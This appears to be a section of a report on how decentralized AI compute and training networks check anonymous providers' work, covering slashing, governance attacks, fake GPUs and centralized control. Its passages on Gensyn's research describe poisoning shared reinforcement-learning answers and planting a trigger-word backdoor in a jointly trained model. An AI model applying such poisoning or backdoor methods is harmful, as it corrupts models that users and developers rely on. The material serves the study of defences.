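Hyperbolic reports that its network processes more than a billion tokens a day, but gives no figures for detected cheating, slashed deposits or false accusations. The arrangement it describes also differs from the one in the proof. Trusted validators repeat the work, and the system checks new providers more often than established ones. This is probably more reliable than a vote among strangers, but customers have to trust whoever chooses the validators.

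Atoma, another network for AI computing, uses a similar method called Sampling Consensus. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024) calls the method ready for production but cites no test. The published evidence therefore supports the mathematics of random checks under stated assumptions, but not the claim that these networks have eliminated cheating.

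Relying on a majority of several providers also has limits. Crynux's *A Practical Verification Mechanism for Decentralized GPU Sharing* proposes sending each job to three random providers and slashing the deposit of any that disagrees with the other two. Crynux calculates that for a 10-cent job, a deposit of $3.78 makes cheating unprofitable even for an attacker with 90 of 100 machines. But this attacker would have a majority in 97% of jobs. It could also avoid slashing by giving false answers only when it had a majority and abandoning the other jobs. Crynux acknowledges this problem and leaves it to its engineers. Unless they solve it, no deposit is large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

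### What code cannot judge

A provider that copies a customer's data can still return the correct answer, so none of these checks detects a leak. Evidence of a leak may also arrive too late. With a ten-day challenge period, the contract would have returned the deposit two weeks before one of the planted links in the Dragos study resurfaced.

A smart contract can receive outside information through an oracle, a service that supplies data to blockchains. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can confirm where information came from, but not whether it is true. A contract could take a penalty from a provider's deposit after receiving an arbitrator's signed ruling that the provider leaked a prompt, but the arbitrator would still decide the case.

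An automatic contract also cannot enforce vague promises of quality. Code can check whether at least eight of ten answers pass a given test, but not whether a report is "professional". It also cannot interpret an incomplete specification. Suppose a contract names the weights of Kimi K2 but not the chat template, and two honest providers use different templates. Their answers differ, and a program that accepts only matching results will find one of them at fault. A judge could ask what the parties meant and whether the mistake was excusable. Dong and colleagues deliberately treat intentional and accidental faults alike, because evidence of intent is hard to collect.

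Settling a dispute can expose confidential data. Zhang and Wang's protocol broadcasts the customer's request to the whole network for a vote, which would be unacceptable for a hospital. Dong and colleagues keep the data off the public blockchain by posting cryptographic commitments, but both providers and the third party still see it. Lee and colleagues add TEEs to Atoma's network to protect confidential data.

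The customer may lie as well. In Atoma's design, a customer could receive the provider's work and then avoid paying by claiming that the attestation had failed. Lee and colleagues propose that the customer report the result of the attestation check before the provider starts. The same approach could not settle disputes about the quality of an answer, because the customer can judge that only after receiving it.

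### Who can change the rules?

Many smart contracts let someone change their code or reverse a decision. That power may belong to the company that wrote the contract, a committee or the holders of voting tokens, which anyone can usually buy. Allen and colleagues warn that votes are for sale and that low turnout lets a minority take control.

White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes an attacker who spent $20,200 on voting tokens and passed a vote that gave it control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker took $1.8 million before operators halted the affected blockchains. One of them, Cosmos Hub, was down for about 24 hours, during which its operators moved 1.73 million tokens from the attacker's account to one controlled by a group of companies. The intervention limited the theft, but operators with this power could also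 return a cheater's deposit or take an honest provider's.

A contract that nobody can change avoids this risk but also can't be repaired. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, a mathematical curve used in many zero-knowledge proofs, was no longer secure. Tornado Cash, a payment service that relied on it, held about $491 million in contracts that nobody could update, so the foundation could only advise users to withdraw their money. A contract that pays for AI work whenever a proof based on BN254 passes would have the same weakness and might pay for a forged proof.

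A contract can require several weeks' notice of any change, so that providers who object can finish their jobs and withdraw their deposits. But this delay also leaves a known flaw unfixed for weeks, unless someone can stop all payments in an emergency. Before paying a deposit, a provider therefore needs to know who can stop the contract and who can return a deposit slashed by mistake.

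## How do open networks hold anonymous providers to account?

Open networks for AI computing let strangers contribute their machines, often identified only by a cryptographic key. Lawsuits and reputation do little to deter such providers, so the networks check work before using it and pay only for what passes. Some also confiscate deposits or rewards. Since 2025, several networks have trained sizeable models this way, but all of them still gave a central party some role, and some admitted only approved providers.

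### Buying training examples from strangers

In spring 2025, Prime Intellect, a company that rents out GPUs and trains open models, used reinforcement learning to produce INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computing as learning from them. Prime Intellect had outside providers generate the attempts and did the training on its own trusted machines. According to the launch announcement for *INTELLECT-2*, anyone could join with as few as four RTX 3090s, graphics cards made for home computers.

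The technical report for *INTELLECT-2* describes how a provider took part:

1. The provider's software tested the machine, registered it on a public ledger and waited for an invitation from a central coordinating program.
2. The provider downloaded the latest weights and compared their hash with the official one.
3. A formula chose the maths and programming problems, using the provider's address, the training step and the number of files it had already submitted. The provider could not pick easy problems.
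4. The provider uploaded its graded attempts with TOPLOC fingerprints.
5. Trusted validators checked a random sample, usually within a minute. Accepted files went into the training. If a file failed, the network slashed the provider and removed it from the pool.

The validators also looked for shortcuts that the fingerprint alone would miss. Text from a cheaper model contains some tokens that the right model would give a probability close to zero. A provider can also save work by ending an answer early, so the validators required the right model to give the end marker a probability above 10% unless the answer had reached the maximum length.

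The providers graded their own attempts, and the validators checked that the grades were within the permitted range. None of the checks described in the technical report repeated the grading, so a provider could apparently have marked a wrong answer as correct. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) explains the penalty but does not give the number of providers or rejected files.

In *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), Prime Intellect used outside machines to write worked solutions for later training, promising "no waitlist, no permission required". The largest model was too big for most machines, so they worked in groups, with each machine running some of the model's layers. The whole group earned its reward if the finished answer passed the check. Otherwise, the validators replayed the layers in order until they found the first faulty machine, which lost its reward.

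The project also made the random choice of tokens checkable. A model can choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker generate the same random numbers, the checker can estimate which token the provider should have chosen. This makes it hard for a provider to submit text from another source.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs produced four million solutions. Checking the work was on average 25 times cheaper than repeating it. Prime Intellect counts all 37 slashes as false alarms but doesn't explain how it established that the providers were honest. It reports no confirmed cheating, which could mean that nobody cheated or that the checks missed it.

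The false-alarm rate was below one in 100,000 solutions, but a provider that produced 10,000 solutions would still have about a 9% chance of wrongly losing at least one reward. That risk is tolerable if the penalty is the pay for a single piece of work, but less so if it is a large deposit.

The company planned to use these problems and solutions in another globally distributed training run, working towards a model called INTELLECT-3. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training that model, which has 106 billion weights, on up to 512 data-centre GPUs, and credits the company's own infrastructure. The model's strong results therefore don't show that the checks on anonymous providers work at this scale.

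### Paying for improvement on Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network made up of subnets, each of which pays providers in tokens for a particular kind of work. On Subnet 3, providers trained language models together from scratch. Each provider trained its own copy of the model on some of the data and submitted an update, a compressed list of proposed changes to the weights. The network averaged the best updates, and every provider continued from the result.

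Providers were free to use more data or better settings than the standard program, so there was no single correct update to compare with theirs. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a scoring system called Gauntlet that instead measures how much an update helps:

score = *L*(θ) − *L*(θ − βΔ).

Here θ is the current weights, Δ is the update and β is a small step size. *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a random sample of text. An update that lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.498 scores 0.002. These scores vary a lot from round to round, so validators rank the providers against one another and keep a running rating of each, much as chess federations do for players.

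All updates are public, so a provider could copy a good one. Gauntlet therefore assigns each provider some data of its own and compares the update's effect on that data with its effect on random data. Honest training usually helps more with the assigned data, while a copied update helps about equally with both. The validator keeps a running average,

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned data − score on random data),

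where γ determines how slowly the average changes. It then multiplies the provider's rating by μ. For a copier, μ stays near zero, and so does its pay. The comparison shows that a provider used its assigned data, but not that it did all the work itself.

Gauntlet also discourages an owner from posing as many providers, because pay grows with the square of the score. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, ten machines working as one provider would earn ten times as much as the same machines registered separately. But this only deters someone who wants the pay. The network scales the selected updates to equal size and weights them equally, so a saboteur registered as five of 15 selected providers would control a third of the average.

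Providers using Gauntlet trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds, and it performed about as well as a conventionally trained one. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) then used Gauntlet to train *Covenant-72B*, a model with 72 billion weights, on 1.1 trillion tokens of text. It scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's much older Llama 2 70B, which had trained on almost twice as much text.

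At least 70 identities contributed to Covenant-72B. An average of 24.4 submitted updates in each round, and the network used updates from 16.9, leaving out nearly a third. Some of the unused updates were surplus, because the network accepted at most 20 per round and was designed to attract more providers than it needed. The participation figures do not separate surplus updates from copied or faulty ones, so they do not measure cheating. Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants because an identity can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, so 70 could be too high.

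Scores deter cheating only if they determine pay. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from all active subnets and found that stake (the number of tokens a participant had committed) strongly predicted earnings, while performance had only a weak effect. This result covers the whole network and may not apply equally to Subnet 3.

Scoring is harder when each provider holds only some of the model's layers, because no provider has a complete update to test. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for Subnet 9 that samples different routes through the machines and uses the resulting losses to estimate each machine's contribution.

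### Useful work that carries poison

When a provider does a job for one customer, a checker can test whether it performed the agreed calculation. A system like Gauntlet instead measures whether an update improves the model, and a harmful update can also improve it. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase hardly affects the average loss, because almost no text in a random sample contains the phrase. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that its scores do not detect.

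Gensyn, a company building a network for machine learning on strangers' computers, has studied this problem in reinforcement learning. In 2025 it launched an open test network, where each provider trained its own model and also learned from answers that others shared. Gensyn ran the network, but each provider graded the shared answers itself. Thousands of machines took part in one demonstration. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) knew of no active network that paid money for this kind of training, so the arrangement had not yet faced providers with much to gain from cheating.

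In one set of experiments, three honest models trained alongside one malicious participant. Within 50 rounds, an unwanted phrase appeared in almost all of the honest models' answers. In another test, more than half of the programs the honest models wrote came to include a software library that an attacker could control. The poisoned answers earned full marks because the grading program checked only the format and the final result. Training then reinforced every token in those answers, including the harmful ones.

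Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences:

- **Checking probabilities.** Each participant rejects answers containing tokens that its own model would be very unlikely to choose. This stopped the phrase and the library but not false arithmetic, and it requires everyone to have the same model.
- **Asking another model.** A separate model with 14 billion weights judges each answer. It stopped the phrase and the library, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false arithmetic. But it also rejected about a quarter of a set of good solutions.

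Neither defence stopped answers that were correct but needlessly long, which make a model more expensive to run. The attackers also did not try to get around the defences, so the results probably overstate how well the defences work.

Prime Intellect's approach is safer in this respect because a provider may submit only what the official model generates. Blagoev and colleagues similarly argue that if all participants have the same model, reproducible arithmetic and public random numbers, any of them can check an answer exactly, which would expose a poisoned one. Gensyn's researchers had already developed such arithmetic for Verde, but the experiments did not use it. However, exact checking prevents providers from improving on the prescribed method, and Gauntlet was designed to reward such improvements.

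Splitting a model by layers among providers gives them another way to attack it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who controlled only one middle section of a model during joint training and could not choose the data. The attacker still planted a backdoor. When a prompt contained the trigger word, the model's score for safe behaviour fell from 80% to 6%. After additional safety training, the backdoor still worked in 60% of cases. Someone therefore has to check a jointly trained model for backdoors even if every provider has earned a good score.

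### Psyche's unfinished check

Psyche, a training network from the AI company Nous Research, tries to compare providers' work more directly. A smart contract on the Solana blockchain assigns the training data at random and chooses some providers as witnesses. The witnesses confirm that the others have shared their results, using a compact record that occasionally lists a missing result as present. Their confirmation does not establish that the results are correct.

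Nous Research wants to check correctness by giving the same data to two providers and comparing their updates. Even honest updates won't match exactly, because of rounding and because each provider's copy of the model differs slightly. The plan therefore measures how similar the updates are, combining three measures because an attacker could get around any one of them alone. As with proof-of-learning, the difficulty is deciding how much difference to tolerate.

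Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* calls a practical version of this check "still an open problem". It describes removing machines that stop responding but does not mention fines for false results. Nous Research planned to begin with a permissioned test network, and *Covenant-72B* classes Psyche's first large run, for a model with 40 billion weights, as open only to approved providers. Restricting access was sensible while nobody could reliably check the work, but it means the run does not show that a network can train a model with anonymous providers.

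### Paying for fine-tuning through 0G

The blockchain company 0G offered fine-tuning to individual customers, combining TEEs with automatic payment. 0G's *Fine-tuning* describes the process:

1. The customer paid into an account on the blockchain and uploaded its data, which the network identified by a hash.
2. The provider trained a LoRA adapter, encrypted it and recorded the hash of the encrypted file on the blockchain.
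3. The customer's software downloaded the file, compared the hashes and confirmed receipt.
4. The provider collected its fee and published the decryption key in a form that only the customer could read.

Holding back the key protected the provider from customers who might take the model without paying. A customer who did not confirm receipt within 48 hours lost access to the model and still owed 30% of the fee. The fee for three passes over 10 million tokens with the larger of the two standard models was about 120 of 0G's tokens, so missing the deadline cost about 36 of those.

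The customer still had to believe several things:

- **The provider did the training.** The matching hashes would not reveal a badly trained adapter.
- **The TEE was genuine and ran safe software.** 0G's program displayed the message "Provider verified", but the guide does not explain what it had verified.
- **The model was worth the fee.** The customer had to confirm receipt before it could decrypt the file. It could plant test phrases in its data, as vTune does, but would learn the result only after paying.
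- **The provider would publish the right key.** The guide describes no way to appeal if it did not.

The blockchain thus enforced payment more reliably than it enforced good work. 0G has since discontinued the service. Its instructions for recovering unspent money on the main network list only one provider, so customers there who distrusted that provider had no alternative.

### Fake GPUs on io.net

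Before a network can check a provider's work, it has to know that the provider's machines exist. In early 2024, the GPU marketplace io.net promised future tokens to people who connected their hardware, and some registered GPUs that did not exist. The company introduced a computing test to detect fake GPUs. On 25 April, attackers used exposed user IDs to alter the descriptions of machines in its database.

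During the clean-up, the number of connected GPUs fell from about 600,000 to 10,000. Some of the machines that disconnected were genuine, but their owners had not restarted them with the new software, so the drop does not show how many were fake. Io.net later tested machines regularly and required owners to lock up tokens before they could earn certain rewards.

Both changes make faking a GPU more expensive, but they do not resolve Douceur's objection that one real GPU can pass several tests held at different times. Paying providers for completed work instead of registration would remove most of the reason to register fake machines.

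### Who can still refuse or stop a provider?

The networks differ in what a newcomer needs and in who keeps control.

| Network or run | What a provider needed | Who kept control |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | A suitable machine and an invitation | Prime Intellect ran the coordination and the training |
| Covenant-72B | Normally at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs | A validator chose which updates to use |
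| Psyche's first large run | Approval | Nous Research set the terms of entry |
| Gensyn's test network | A computer able to train a small model | Gensyn ran the network |

Even when invitations are automatic, whoever runs the program that sends them can withhold them. *INTELLECT-2* acknowledges that its coordinating program was centralized and describes plans to replace it with a peer-to-peer network. Hardware requirements can exclude people just as effectively. Covenant-72B let providers join without approval, but they needed eight of Nvidia's most expensive GPUs, which few individuals own.

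Control over payment became the subject of a public dispute in April 2026, when Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the three-person group that approves changes to the network and of suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets. In his first public replies, Steeves announced that ownership of a subnet would in future depend on how long its team committed its tokens, but he did not address the accusations.

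If Dare is right, one person could stop payments to every provider on a subnet, whatever their scores. Providers are also paid in the network's own token, which can lose value. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours of the announcement, which would have reduced the value of providers' earnings and any deposits they held in it.

Allen and colleagues observe that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B both achieved some real openness by letting strangers contribute machines, but that does not mean the contributors control the rules, the payments or the finished model.

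Central control can also help with accountability. A named operator can reverse a false slash, discard a poisoned update and sign a contract with the customer. A customer that relies on such an operator should examine the operator's record and terms as carefully as any other provider's.
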